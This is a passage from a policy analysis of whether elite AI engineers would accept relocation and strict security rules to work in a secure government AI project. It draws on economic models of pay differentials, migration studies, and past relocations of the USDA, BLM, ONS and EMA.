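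Some of the rules would apply outside work. The task force's draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Staff at the third level and above would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth level they would also have to give notice of travel, and at the fifth they would face restrictions on what they did after leaving. These restrictions could matter more than working in a windowless room to an engineer who hoped to return to a frontier lab after two years.

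All this can happen in a city. Many SCIFs are in ordinary office buildings in and around Washington, and their staff go home to the suburbs in the evening. Some of the engineers whom Ball expected to refuse North Dakota might therefore refuse a SCIF in San Francisco too, while others might put up with one if they could keep their homes and friends.

### How many people the rules would cover

Nevo told AI Frontiers, in the article that quoted Ball's prediction, that putting a whole organisation inside a SCIF was "very, very far" from the real SL5 proposals. He explained that most work in the labs does not require direct read access to the full weights of a frontier model. SL5 rules would cover only the most sensitive components and the small groups who work on them directly. He conceded that most staff would be unhappy with such extreme isolation, but said most would not face it.

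This is a good answer for the weights. RAND found that people use weights often but can usually do so through interfaces that prevent copying. For example, a researcher can test how a model responds to a new kind of question without opening the file that contains the model's weights.

According to the same study, a model's architecture, the basic design that engineers choose before training, is harder to protect than the weights. An engineer can leave with it in their head, and many more people need to know it, including those who look for improvements and those who make the model run faster. The RAND study did not cover the protection of architecture or source code. Nevo's small groups are therefore the people who need access to the weights, while most of the research staff could know valuable ideas.

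RAND's 2026 report on protecting ideas, which Nevo wrote with Brass-Gershovich and others, describes much harsher conditions. At the highest security level, staff could discuss protected ideas only in approved secure places, could not work on them remotely and would face travel restrictions. They might also have to live on or next to the site. Only people cleared by a single country could see the most sensitive ideas, which in an American project would exclude many of the foreign engineers now working in the labs.

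This doesn't contradict what Nevo told AI Frontiers, because the report does not recommend the highest level for every idea. A company could protect its weights at level four and its ideas at level two. It would have to decide which ideas justified stricter security, and it would make little sense to have someone relocate to protect an idea that rivals will discover in a few weeks.

A project could also reduce the number of people who know each secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a researcher choosing training data, who needs to know how a secret training method responds to different data. The team that developed the method could give her a summary of the results without the method itself. At the highest level, she would not know who worked on that team. This limits what any one spy can steal. But AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas,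 and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that strict separation would make this harder.

The report's evidence on that drawback is limited. It draws on 20 experts, mostly in security, and only one had expertise in AI research. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered measures such as shielded buildings essential against foreign states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. The experts largely agreed that strict security would slow research, but disagreed on whether the protection would justify the slowdown.

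The task force's draft would also put more people in sealed rooms than Nevo's answer implies. Thiergart and colleagues would require SCIF-style rooms for anyone who used the sealed network, including researchers who never touched the weights. Only people at the highest of the five sensitivity levels could enter without an escort, so a project with hundreds of researchers would need to vet most of them to that level or employ many escorts. This is a first draft, and it would let a lab follow fewer of the building rules if the lab only wanted to protect its weights. But if a project also wants to protect its ideas, Nevo's "small groups" could include most of its researchers.

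More people could work in sealed rooms without moving to an isolated site. The same draft allows the sealed network to include remote offices "such as in San Francisco", as long as they meet the same physical standards as the other sites. Of the recent security proposals, only RAND's raises the possibility of staff living on site, and only at its highest security level for protecting ideas.

### Four possible layouts

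Suppose a project employs 300 elite AI engineers, of whom 40 need direct access to the weights. In each layout below, the main computers are at a guarded site far from any large city. The security ratings are rough judgements based on the proposals above.

| Layout | Protection of weights | Protection of ideas | Engineers who move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the isolated site | Very strong | Very strong if the site is closed, weaker if people come and go freely | 300 |
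| Core team at the site, the rest in ordinary city offices | Very strong | Strong only for ideas that the core team keeps to itself | 40 |
| Only machines and operators at the site | Strong if the interfaces and network links are secure | Weak | 0 |
| Machines at the site, engineers in secure city offices | Strong if the interfaces and network links are secure | Strong at work, weaker outside it | 0 |

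The frontier labs already use a looser version of the third layout. OpenAI, for example, uses a large data centre in Abilene, Texas, more than 1,200 miles from its San Francisco headquarters. Technicians work at the data centre, and researchers use the machines over a network. Elite engineers can therefore build frontier models without living near the computers, though the labs' current security is much weaker than SL5. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker said labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, though this would probably become less common. RAND's standard for SL2 already forbids storing weights this way.

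Recruitment would be hardest if everyone had to move. In the earlier worked example, 756 elite engineers could eventually get a clearance, and the project would have to persuade 40 percent of them to relocate. If only a core team of 40 had to move, the project would need to persuade 5 percent. Including everyone who knew the full training method might increase the core team to 100 people, or 13 percent. The core team would probably be the most experienced engineers, who have the best offers elsewhere, so persuading even 5 percent could be difficult.

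If the offices were secure but in a city, engineers would not have to move, but they would still face vetting and windowless rooms. If the project required government clearances for everyone, it would still need 300 people from the same pool of 756. They might also reveal secrets after work, in a city full of people from rival labs. A closed site would reduce that risk, but only by controlling much of its residents' private lives, which would make it even harder to find people willing to live there.

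The operators would have to live near the machines in every layout. They would also need to pass vetting, but they would not need to know how to train a frontier model, so the project could hire them from the much larger data-centre industry or train people who already live nearby.

The number of researchers who need access may also fall. Thiergart and colleagues expect the main users of SL5 to be labs that are close to fully automating AI research. In their design, the protected models would write and run many of the experiments on the sealed network. A project at this stage might need only a few dozen people to direct the research, and it could offer each of them a great deal to relocate. But each would probably know far more of the project's secrets than a typical researcher does now, which would strengthen the case for strict controls on them.

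The choice between city offices and an isolated site also depends on whether the connections between sites can be protected from a determined state, which security specialists have not settled. Thiergart and colleagues would encrypt these connections twice, with equipment from two different suppliers, but they are not sure that this would be enough. Former cyber operatives told Harris and Harris that even private fibre-optic lines between distant data centres are highly vulnerable.

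A spy who tapped the line between San Francisco and the data centre could not quickly copy the weights, because the limit on data leaving the enclave would still apply. But the spy might read the researchers' code, results and messages, which contain the ideas that secure offices are supposed to protect. If the project could not secure the line, it would have to accept the risk, carry data between the sites by hand, or move the engineers to the data centre.

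## How a required move changes the decision to accept a job

Requiring engineers to move to the data centre would change the job on offer, and some who would have taken the same work in San Francisco would turn it down in the desert. Economists use the term "compensating differential" for the extra pay that gets people to accept an unpleasant feature of a job. Adam Smith gave the example of public hangmen, who earned high wages for work that most people found repellent.

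Sherwin Rosen's *The theory of equalizing differences* (1987) sets out the modern version of the theory. In the simplest case, equally able workers choose between clean workplaces and dirty ones. Each worker takes the dirty job only if the extra pay is enough, in their own view, to make up for the dirt. Employers with dirty jobs raise wages until they have enough applicants.

The resulting premium equals the smallest premium that the last worker to accept would have taken. Most of the others would have accepted less, and people who hate dirty work don't take the job. Williams (2015), in the MIT lecture notes *Equalizing wage differentials*, stresses that the premium therefore measures only the preferences of the worker who is nearly indifferent about taking the job.

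The isolation premium is the extra pay needed to get someone to live and work at an isolated site. In the earlier clearance example, 756 elite AI engineers could eventually be cleared and the project needed 300. The premium would have to be high enough to attract the 300 least reluctant engineers, but not the other 456. The project might therefore fill its posts even if a survey showed that the typical engineer would hate North Dakota.

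Rosen's theory also covers the employer's choice. A steelworks can buy cleaner equipment or pay higher wages to workers who accept the smoke, and it does whichever is cheaper. If its security advisers thought a city office could be made as secure as the isolated site, a government could compare the cost of doing so with the isolation premium.

### The decision rule

An engineer accepts the government's offer when:

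government pay + value of the mission − cost of the move and isolation > pay in the outside option

All terms are in dollars a year. The mission term covers patriotism, influence, curiosity and whatever else the engineer likes about the work. It is negative for someone who objects to working for the security agencies. Nobody has measured this term for elite AI engineers, but it must be large for some of them. A researcher who left a $1 million job for the British AI Security Institute's top advertised salary, about $193,000, would have to value the work at more than $800,000 a year.

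Part of the cost of moving comes only once, so it matters less the longer the engineer expects to stay. A $200,000 loss on a hurried house sale equals $100,000 a year over a two-year posting and $40,000 a year over five years. Isolation, however, may be easier to bear for two years than for five.

The rule gives a yes or no for one person. To turn it into a share of acceptances, economists often use a logistic curve:

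share accepting = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(gap ÷ spread))

The gap is how much better the average engineer's best alternative is than the offered job, after counting the appeal of the mission and the drawbacks of isolation. The spread reflects how much engineers differ in their tastes and circumstances. If the gap is zero, half of them accept. A larger gap lowers that share, but slowly if the spread is large, because more engineers have unusual tastes or circumstances that make them want the job anyway.

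The following numbers are illustrative. In the earlier four-year comparison, the lab's package came to $1.95 million a year and critical position pay to $253,100. If the average engineer valued the mission at $700,000 a year, the gap would narrow to about $1 million. With a spread of $500,000, about 12 percent would accept. If isolation cost the average engineer another $300,000 a year, the gap would widen to $1.3 million and about 7 percent would accept.

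| Spread | Accept without isolation | Accept with isolation |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| $500,000 | 11.9% | 6.9% |
| $1,000,000 | 26.9% | 21.4% |

In the middle row, isolation cuts the number of engineers the project could hire from a pool of 756 by about two fifths, from 90 to 52. Both numbers are far below 300, so in this example the project would fail even without the move to the desert. But 52 would be enough for a core team of 40 if everyone else could stay in a city.

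The table also shows how much the results depend on the spread, the number we know least about. With a spread of $250,000, only about four people would go to the isolated site, too few to fill even the small core team.

### Whether money or pay law is the limit

Paying 300 engineers an isolation premium of $300,000 each would cost $90 million a year. This would only cancel out the effect of isolation and bring acceptance back to 12 percent. To persuade 300 out of 756, the project would also have to close most of the remaining gap, which would take about $1.09 million per engineer, or $327 million a year.

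These are small sums for a project that buys computing on the scale of a frontier lab. The isolation premium is 0.2 percent of the $41.7 billion a year used earlier to illustrate Anthropic's computing costs, and the full $327 million is 0.8 percent. The same sums would be large for a small agency such as the American testing centre, whose whole budget is $10 million a year.

Legal limits on pay would constrain the government long before its budget did, as with ordinary salaries. The premium alone exceeds the usual $253,100 ceiling for critical position pay, and it would take almost half of the $671,000 that a national laboratory's contractor could charge for one person in 2025. A frontier lab working under contract could pay its own staff to move if the contract price covered it.

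A flat premium would also overpay most of the people who accepted. In the example with 12 percent acceptance, the average recruit would be about $530,000 a year better off than in their outside option, including the value they place on the mission. A project could save money by negotiating with each engineer separately, but engineers talk about pay, and those who came for less would soon find out that others were paid more.

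Making the site less isolated might cost less than paying the premium. If a return flight to San Francisco cost $1,000, the project could fly 300 engineers home on 48 weekends a year for $14.4 million, less than a sixth of the premium. But the engineers could then see their friends from other labs on those weekends, which is partly what the security planners wanted to prevent.

### What economists have measured

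John Kennan and James Walker produced the best-known estimate of what it costs people to move in *The Effect of Expected Income on Individual Migration Decisions* (2011). They followed young white American men with a high-school education and modelled their moves between states as a series of choices. They found that expected income substantially influenced where the men went, but that many stayed in places where they could expect to earn less. They explained this in their model with a moving cost of about $312,000 for the average mover, in 2010 dollars.

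Kennan and Walker's figure is close to the $300,000 in the worked example only by coincidence. It is the cost of one move, which would come to $78,000 a year over a four-year stay. It also leaves out the personal reasons that make someone want to go at a particular moment. *Moving Cost Magnitudes in Moving Cost Models* (Howard, 2024) points out that when researchers count those reasons as part of the moving cost, the average cost for people who actually move is negative, because people tend to move when they have a good reason to.

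Howard also shows that these estimates depend heavily on how the economist divides up the map. He imagines two versions of the same model of American migration, one that treats every house as a separate place and one that divides the country into odd-numbered and even-numbered addresses. The estimated cost of moving is more than five times as high in the first version, even though both describe the same people making the same moves. So the $312,000 is useful for predicting migration within Kennan and Walker's model, but a government shouldn't use it to decide how much to offer a recruit for moving.

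Asking people directly avoids some of these problems. In *Understanding Migration Aversion using Elicited Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*, Koşar, Ransom and van der Klaauw (2020) used a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey to ask people how likely they would be to choose staying put or moving to each of two other places. They varied income, housing costs, crime, schools, distance from family and other details, and told people to assume that everything else was the same. From the answers, they estimated how much income each of the other details was worth.

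On average, the personal cost of moving was equivalent to about 100 percent of household income, or $54,000, in addition to moving expenses. It was 34 percent for people who called themselves mobile and 230 percent for those who called themselves rooted. The median was only $31,000, because a minority with very high costs pulled up the average. About a fifth of people had a cost of zero or less, so they would have moved for no extra income. These figures exclude the 12 percent of respondents who said they would not move in any of the scenarios.

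Answers to hypothetical questions can be unreliable, but Koşar and colleagues compared the answers they collected with what people went on to do. Those who later moved had much lower estimated moving costs than those who stayed. For a government AI project, the most useful finding is how much people differ in their willingness to move, because the project needs only a few hundred engineers and can recruit from those more willing.

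The other relevant evidence is about working from home. People who work from home have more choice about where they live, whereas an engineer in a sealed room at a remote site has to be there in person. The value people put on working from home is therefore a rough guide to part of what engineers would give up by taking the government job.

In *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, Mas and Pallais (2017) built an experiment into the hiring process of a national call centre. They advertised jobs in 68 metropolitan areas and asked about 7,000 applicants to choose between an ordinary office job and an alternative, with randomly chosen differences in pay. The average applicant would give up 8 percent of wages for the option of working from home, and 20 percent to avoid a job in which the employer set their schedule at short notice, mainly because they didn't want to work evenings and weekends.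 Almost 40 percent of applicants would refuse such a job even if it paid 25 percent more than a nine-to-five one.

Call-centre applicants have little in common with elite AI engineers. In *Home Sweet Home*, Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia (2025) studied a more similar group of 1,396 American technology workers, many of them software engineers and data scientists. They collected the real job offers each worker received between May 2023 and December 2024 and recorded which one the worker took or expected to take. The average job paid $239,000 a year. The workers would give up about 25 percent of their pay for a partly or fully remote job, although the true figure could plausibly be from 10.5 to 40.7 percent.

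This is several times what earlier studies had found. Part of the difference comes from who was studied. In a separate national survey, the average respondent would give up 7 percent of pay to work remotely, but IT workers earning more than $150,000 would give up 15.8 percent. Cullen and colleagues suspect that people also understate their preferences in surveys, perhaps because they fear employers will use the answers to cut pay.

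For the lab package of $1.95 million a year, 25 percent is almost $490,000, and the plausible range is about $205,000 to $794,000. The $300,000 in the worked example is about 15 percent, towards the lower end of that range. But some lab engineers already choose to spend most of their week in the office and would lose little, while engineers who moved to an isolated site would also lose city life, which this figure does not include.

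The same data suggest that a government can recruit some workers while paying less than firms. The basic model used by Cullen and colleagues implies that if one of two otherwise similar jobs paid twice as much as the other, about 30 percent of workers would still choose the lower-paying one. If a firm offered $1.95 million and the government offered $253,100, about 7 percent would choose the government, before counting the mission or the location. This calculation extends the model far beyond the salaries in the data, so it is only a rough check on the worked example, but it suggests that a few recruits would come even at today's federal pay.

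The workers also valued an employer's reputation. They would give up about 22 percent of pay for an employer rated one star higher out of five on Glassdoor, a site where staff review their employers, but only about 6 percent for a state with a noticeably higher quality of life. Differences between whole states are a poor guide to the effect of a fenced site within one, but a government with a bad reputation as an employer may lose more engineers over its reputation than over its choice of state.

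A government can't simply look up the isolation premium in existing wage data. Cullen and colleagues compared people with the same job title at the same company, in the same place and with similar experience, and found that remote staff earned 1.1 percent more, although the researchers had expected them to earn less. This may be because employers give their most talented workers both higher pay and the freedom to work from home.

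### A partner's career

The whole household bears the costs of a move. Economists call someone who gives up a good move for the sake of a partner a "tied stayer". Suppose a job in the desert would be worth $150,000 a year more to an engineer than their current one, but the engineer's partner would have to give up a $200,000 job to move there. The couple would be $50,000 a year worse off, so they stay.

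Large cities make it easier for both partners in a couple to find good jobs. *Power Couples* (Costa and Kahn, 2000) used census data to study young American couples in which both partners had degrees. In 1940, 32 percent of them lived in metropolitan areas of at least two million people. That share rose to 39 percent in 1970 and 50 percent in 1990, but it rose much less for couples without degrees. Over the same period, the share of graduate couples in which the wife worked rose from 20 to 73 percent. Costa and Kahn concluded that these couples were gathering in big cities mainly because both partners needed careers.

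Compton and Pollak (2004), in *Why Are Power Couples Increasingly Concentrated in Large Metropolitan Areas?*, disagreed. They think that more graduate couples live in big cities because single graduates go there and meet each other. The census shows where couples live but not how they got there, so Compton and Pollak used a survey that followed the same families over time. Between 1980 and 1993, couples in which both partners had degrees were no more likely to move to a big city than couples in which only the husband did. Their case got stronger when the 2000 census showed that the share of graduate couples in the largest cities had fallen.

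Compton and Pollak have the better evidence on why couples moved to cities. Their results may reflect wives of that generation usually following their husbands and accepting the harm to their own careers, so they don't show that moving is harmless to a partner. An elite engineer today is more likely to have a partner who also earns a lot and would be less willing to give up a career. But the engineer is probably the higher earner, and in a study of 30 two-career couples that Compton and Pollak cite, the partner with the better-paid career usually decided where the couple lived.

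A site near a university or national laboratory would be easier on partners than one surrounded by farmland. Compton and Pollak also cite research in which the mix of local jobs mattered more to wives' careers than the size of the town. If the partner is also an engineer, the project could hire both of them. But it could offer little to a surgeon or a co-owner of a San Francisco law firm. In those cases, the engineer might have to go alone and fly home at weekends.

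Single engineers don't have this problem, but many would like to meet a partner. Costa and Kahn mention that large cities attract single people partly for that reason. A closed site with 300 engineers, most of them probably men, would offer few chances to meet one.

### Family, schools and colleagues

People who move away from relatives may lose more than the convenience they expect to lose. The median person in the survey by Koşar and colleagues would give up more than 40 percent of household income to live near family. Even people who called themselves mobile would give up 29 percent. Many elite AI engineers came from abroad and already live thousands of miles from their parents, so living near family may matter less to them. But moving would be a serious loss for engineers who have a grandmother in Palo Alto looking after their children.

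The survey also found that households with children cared more than others about good schools. Schooling is one of the easier problems for a government to solve, because it can build a school and hire excellent teachers for far less than $90 million a year, though that won't make a 15-year-old happy about leaving friends.

Engineers would also lose regular contact with people at other labs. Some of that contact is social, but engineers also use it to learn what works and to find their next job. Security rules would restrict it even in a city, so only part of this loss comes from the location.

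Inventors also seem to get less done when fewer people in their field work nearby. Enrico Moretti (2021) studied this in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, using American patents from 1971 to 2007. In Rochester, New York, the decline of the camera company Kodak roughly halved the local high-tech industry. Inventors there who had never worked for Kodak or in photography became about 21 percent less productive relative to inventors in other cities.

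Moretti then followed inventors across the country as their local clusters grew or shrank, or as they moved to other clusters. He estimated that an inventor whose cluster was a tenth as large would produce about 14 percent fewer patents. If AI researchers at an isolated site lost as much productivity, a team of 300 would get as much done as about 258 people in San Francisco. The government would lose this output on top of paying the isolation premium, and an ambitious engineer would have another reason to stay away.

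Patents are a poor measure of progress in frontier AI because labs keep many of their best methods secret. The estimate also assumes that most of the field stays behind. If the leading labs merged and moved their core researchers to one place, as Aschenbrenner imagined, the most important part of the cluster would move with them. The engineers might even learn more than before, because colleagues from rival labs could share their work with each other.

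### Why very high pay changes the sums

It isn't clear how to apply estimates from ordinary workers to an elite engineer earning $1.95 million a year. The average moving cost in the New York Fed survey was $54,000, or 100 percent of household income. Moving would be a minor expense for the engineer if the dollar amount applies, but would cost nearly $2 million if the percentage does. Even for engineers who call themselves mobile, the two estimates would be far apart, at $23,000 and about $660,000.

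The percentage is probably more accurate for comforts that money can buy. An extra $100,000 changes a call-centre worker's life but makes little difference to someone who already has $10 million, so the richer person needs more money to make up for the same unpleasantness. Healthcare Economist (2012), a blog that reviewed Rosen's work, noted that more capable workers typically have the best working conditions. They can afford to give up some pay for comfort. Compensating differentials are hard to see in wage data because the people with the most pleasant jobs are often the best paid.

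Other difficulties of moving don't grow with income in the same way. A rich engineer can keep a house in San Francisco, hire a private tutor and charter a plane, and a partner who wants to stop working can do so. Wealth makes it easier to cope with a remote site, but it also makes extra pay for isolation less persuasive.

The decision rule in dollars becomes less reliable for engineers whom Anthropic's listing made rich. They may not move for more money, but they might move to work on a problem they badly want to solve. A government would have more success by improving the work, the leadership and the length of the posting than by raising the premium.

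The studies also describe moves that people could reverse. A worker who dislikes Denver can leave, but an engineer at a closed site might face limits on travel, phones and later jobs, which none of the estimates account for.

### Who refuses first

Engineers with the best outside options have the most to give up. Suppose half the pool faces a gap of $500,000 a year and the other half, whom the labs value more, faces a gap of $2 million. With the spread of $500,000 used before, 27 percent of the first group would accept, but fewer than 2 percent of the second. About 94 percent of the recruits would come from the less valued group. The project might fill its posts and still lack the people who know how to manage a large training run.

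Higher pay for everyone would fix this only if it were high enough to attract the second group, and then the project would overpay the first. The project would do better to offer more to the most valuable people, which is normal at the labs but awkward under federal pay scales. The example may be too pessimistic, because a larger offer from a lab may not tempt engineers who are already rich.

One refusal can also lead to others, because engineers care who they will work with and each well-known researcher who says no makes the job less attractive to the next person. Early acceptances by a few respected people can likewise lead others to accept.

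A small change to the worked example shows how strong this effect would have to be to make a large difference. Suppose the gap is $1.3 million for an engineer who expects none of the others to come, and shrinks as more of them accept. If having everyone there were worth $1 million a year to each engineer, about 8 percent would accept, hardly more than before. If it were worth $2.6 million, there would be two stable outcomes with the same pay, site and engineers. About 12 percent would go if engineers expected about 12 percent of the others to go, and 88 percent would go if they expected 88 percent.

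Nobody knows how much elite AI engineers would pay to keep working with their colleagues, but they have shown that they can act together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had said it would hire them all. The board gave way within days, so few of them had to act on the threat. They also had a financial motive, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares, and Microsoft's offer did not require them to move to a desert.

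A government could use this by recruiting whole teams. It could let engineers agree to join only if a set number of named colleagues also agreed, and move nobody until enough had done so, so that the first to sign up would not arrive at a half-empty laboratory. Clearance rules would make this harder, because many teams include foreign nationals who could not join a classified project. An American engineer willing to move with the whole team might refuse to go without those colleagues.

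## What happened when employers required staff to move

Governments have sometimes moved whole offices of specialists to another city. In three of the four best-documented cases, most of the staff left their jobs instead of moving. None of these people built AI models, but they faced an actual choice rather than a hypothetical survey question.

### Two research agencies in Kansas City

In August 2018 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) announced that it would move two research agencies out of Washington. The Economic Research Service (ERS) mostly employs economists who study food and farming, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) awards research grants. The department chose Kansas City in June 2019, giving staff about a month to decide whether to move and until September 30 to report for work. Those who declined would lose their jobs, according to the Portland Press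 Herald's *Many USDA workers plan to quit as research agencies move* (2019).

Agri-Pulse's *About one third of NIFA, ERS employees agree to KC move* reported that by the July deadline, 145 people had agreed to move to Kansas City and 250 had refused or not replied. A Kansas City development official who had campaigned for the move called this "very strong for any HQ relocation".

Some of the 145 evidently changed their minds. About 75 percent of the affected staff left rather than move, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Relocation of the USDA Research Agencies* (2020). In February 2020 the two agencies together had 211 permanent staff, about a third of full strength, including people the department had allowed to stay in Washington.

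The departures reduced the agencies' output. Government Executive (2023) reported that ERS published half as many journal articles and research reports in fiscal 2020 as in fiscal 2018. ERS kept up its market outlook reports, which the law requires, by prioritizing them over research. NIFA lost seven of its eight budget staff in a year. By the end of March 2020, it had made no payments on that year's grants to agricultural universities, although in earlier years at least a third of these grants had received a payment by then.

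These details come mostly from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In *Agency Relocations* (2022), GAO found that staffing and output had largely recovered two years after the move. But by then 66 percent of ERS staff and 79 percent of NIFA staff had worked there for two years or less. Before the move, more than four fifths of each agency's staff had been there for more than two years.

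New staff can learn some jobs quickly. NIFA's rebuilt workforce processed the next round of competitive grants faster than the agency had in any of the previous five years, though officials told GAO that many factors affect processing times. Grant processing follows set procedures, unlike much of frontier model training.

Relaxing the location requirement also helped the agencies recover. NIFA hired 71 people into permanently remote jobs between August 2021 and May 2022, and its officials said remote jobs seemed to attract more candidates. A government AI project could offer remote jobs for unclassified work but not for work in a SCIF.

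Many staff distrusted the reasons for the move. Their union called it an attempt to "hollow out and dismantle USDA science", according to NPR's *Future of key farming research uncertain as 2/3 of USDA staff say* (2019). The acting White House chief of staff gave them some grounds for suspicion when he praised the relocations as "a wonderful way to streamline government". USDA had not consulted employees, and GAO found that the department's economic case implicitly assumed nobody would leave.

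Engineers recruited for an AI project that the president badly wanted to succeed would have less reason to suspect that the government hoped they would quit. Even among the staff required to move to Kansas City, some went because they cared about the work. Tom Bewick, a programme leader at NIFA, told Illinois Public Media, in *Critics Of Relocating USDA Research Agencies Point To Brain Drain*, that he and some colleagues were moving to preserve the institute's scientific standing. He expected to take a $5,000 pay cut, and his wife planned to stay in Virginia to keep her job.

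### The Bureau of Land Management

The Bureau of Land Management manages about a tenth of the land in the United States, most of it in the West. In July 2019 it announced that it would move its headquarters from Washington to Grand Junction, a Colorado city of about 65,000 people. Most of the headquarters jobs would go to other offices across the West.

In *Bureau of Land Management* (2021), GAO counted 176 people who were required to move, of whom 41, or 23 percent, accepted. Vacant headquarters jobs rose from 121 in July 2019 to 326 in March 2020. There were still 142 in May 2021, partly because of restrictions on hiring.

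An earlier GAO report found a much higher number of acceptances, 90 of 179 people, according to The Wildlife Society's *Report finds BLM did not adequately assess HQ move*. The two reports may have counted acceptances differently, but the number of people willing to move also seems to have fallen over time at the agriculture department. A government AI project would be unwise to assume that every engineer who agrees to move will do so.

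Managers told GAO that the vacancies delayed new guidance, and one said their office had sometimes relied on outdated policies. The bureau filled gaps by borrowing people from its state offices, which left those offices short-staffed.

Grand Junction comes closest to being an isolated site among these cases. One employee complained to GAO that it had no direct flights to Washington. The Interior Department later said that only three of the 41 people who relocated had gone there. That is a poor result, but the bureau had assigned only about 27 headquarters jobs to the city, so the figure is weak evidence of how many of the 176 would have gone if all the jobs had been there.

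In September 2021, 13 months after the bureau finished the move, a new secretary of the interior announced that the headquarters would return to Washington. An engineer who sold a house to move to a government site in the desert would also risk a later administration reversing the move.

### Britain's statistics office

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) produces Britain's figures for economic growth, inflation and trade. From 2005 it moved most of its London work to Newport in south Wales, mainly to save money. Charlie Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, examined the results in the *Bean Review* (2016), an official study of British economic statistics.

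The ONS had just over 1,000 staff in London in April 2005. Only 101 moved, to Newport or to an office in Hampshire, and close to 90 percent left the organisation within a few years. Some would have left anyway, but Bean thought the proportion who left was far higher than normal.

The effects at the ONS lasted much longer than in Kansas City. In 2011 the ONS announced that construction had grown by 2.3 percent in a quarter, when the correct figure was 0.5 percent. Someone had copied numbers from the wrong column of a spreadsheet, and a journalist noticed the error. A later review attributed it to inexperience. Bean concluded that the loss of expertise had significantly harmed the quality of ONS statistics for a decade, though not necessarily permanently.

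Hiring more people did not quickly solve the problem. The team that compiles the national accounts grew from 107 full-time staff in 2006 to 169 in 2015, yet it struggled to introduce new international standards. Most of the other countries Bean surveyed introduced them with few or no extra staff. He wasn't sure why the ONS found it so hard, but suggested the loss of experienced staff, low qualifications and old technology as possible reasons.

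Bean described national accounts skills as highly specialised and largely learned on the job. The same is true of the skills needed to manage a large training run, so the ONS's experience is probably a better guide than NIFA's to what a frontier lab would lose if most of its senior engineers refused to move. The loss would also harm a lab sooner, because AI methods change much faster than national accounts do.

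Bean advised the ONS not to move back, because that would drive out a second set of experienced people. He recommended a larger London office instead, closer to the Treasury and the Bank of England. The ONS planned to have one within a year, according to Civil Service World's *Office for National Statistics will have increased London presence "within a year"*.

He also cited the successful move of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, to the small city of Exeter in 2003. It has since built close ties with universities, and Bean wrote that it attracts applicants with mathematical and technical backgrounds because it is a leader in its field. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's view that good people will follow the best work, although weather forecasters have far fewer well-paid alternatives than elite AI engineers.

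### Medicines regulators choose between 19 cities

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates new drugs for the European Union. It had about 900 staff in London when Britain voted in 2016 to leave the EU, which meant the agency had to move out of Britain. Nineteen cities offered to host it.

In September 2017 the agency asked its staff how likely they were to stay with it in each of the 19 cities. The survey is unusually useful because the same people considered the same jobs in many places. About 92 percent answered, according to Endpoints News' *EMA warns HQ move may cause major turmoil*, and the predicted loss of staff ranged from 19 percent in the most popular city to 94 percent in the least popular.

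The agency sorted the cities into four groups and published them before EU governments made their choice (EMA, 2017). At least 65 percent of staff said they would probably move to Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Milan or Vienna. Fewer than 30 percent said the same of Athens, Bratislava, Bucharest, Helsinki, Malta, Sofia, Warsaw or Zagreb, according to the Center for Biosimilars. The other six cities fell in between. *Politico* reported that Amsterdam was the favourite and that at least nine in ten staff would have quit if the agency had moved to Warsaw, Bucharest or Sofia, according to a summary in *EU drugs watchdog staff favour move to Amsterdam* (2017).

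None of the unpopular places was isolated. Most of the staff would have refused to move to Warsaw, which has well over a million people, or to Helsinki, which is among the richest cities in Europe. If nine in ten medical regulators would leave a good job to avoid living in a large capital city, Ball's prediction about rural North Dakota looks plausible.

However, the survey probably overestimates how many staff would have refused to move. Staff knew that their answers could influence the choice of city, so those who wanted Amsterdam had a reason to say they would resign if the job moved to Sofia. Some may also have objected to a pay cut, because EU salaries depend on the cost of living in the host country and would have been lower in a cheaper city. A government AI project could avoid this problem by paying people the same wherever they worked.

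In November 2017 EU governments chose Amsterdam over Milan by drawing lots after a tied vote. As a result, only the Amsterdam forecast could be checked against what staff did.

By the summer of 2018 the agency expected to lose about 30 percent of its staff, more than the survey had suggested. DutchNews' *Three in 10 EMA staff won’t move to Amsterdam* (2018) gave several reasons. Dutch employment law made it hard to keep 135 people on short-term contracts, some staff faced pay cuts of up to 24 percent, housing was scarce, and the city had no EU-funded international school.

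In the end the loss was smaller than that. The agency moved in March 2019 but let people work from London for several months if they needed to. In June, 464 of its 776 staff had moved and 312 were still working from London, mostly for personal reasons, according to Agence Europe's *European Medicines Agency is having difficulty continuing its activities* (2019). That arrangement had ended by October, when the agency had about 730 people in Amsterdam, 20 percent fewer than it used to have in London, as Brennan (2019) reported in *EMA Staff Losses Tick Up as Workload Increases*.

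New recruits had replaced some of those who left, so the shortfall isn't an exact count of refusals. pharmaphorum's *EMA counts the cost of Brexit in lost staff and narrower workload* (2019) put the share who opted out at around 25 percent. By either figure, the survey's best case of 19 percent was only slightly optimistic.

The agency kept evaluating medicines throughout the move. It had started preparing in May 2017, before anyone knew the destination. Wathion explains in *Relocation towards business recovery pathway* that the agency ranked its activities by importance and suspended the least important as staff left. According to EMA's *Annual activity report 2019* (2020), its management board was satisfied that the agency had maintained quality and continuity, though with a reduced work programme.

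EMA took longer to recover fully. It planned to return to normal in June 2020 but postponed this because of COVID-19, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. It did not lift the continuity plan until 2023, when it was gradually restarting suspended work. The pandemic probably caused much of that delay.

### Why Amsterdam went better than Kansas City

| Organisation | Staff asked to move | Share who moved | Recovery |
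|---|---|---|---|
| ERS and NIFA | About 395 | About 25% | Staffing and output largely back after two years |
| Bureau of Land Management | 176 | 23% | Vacancies still above their starting level after 22 months |
| ONS | Just over 1,000 | About 10% | Quality still affected a decade later |
| EMA | About 900 | Roughly 75–80% | Core work continued, some other work still suspended in 2023 |

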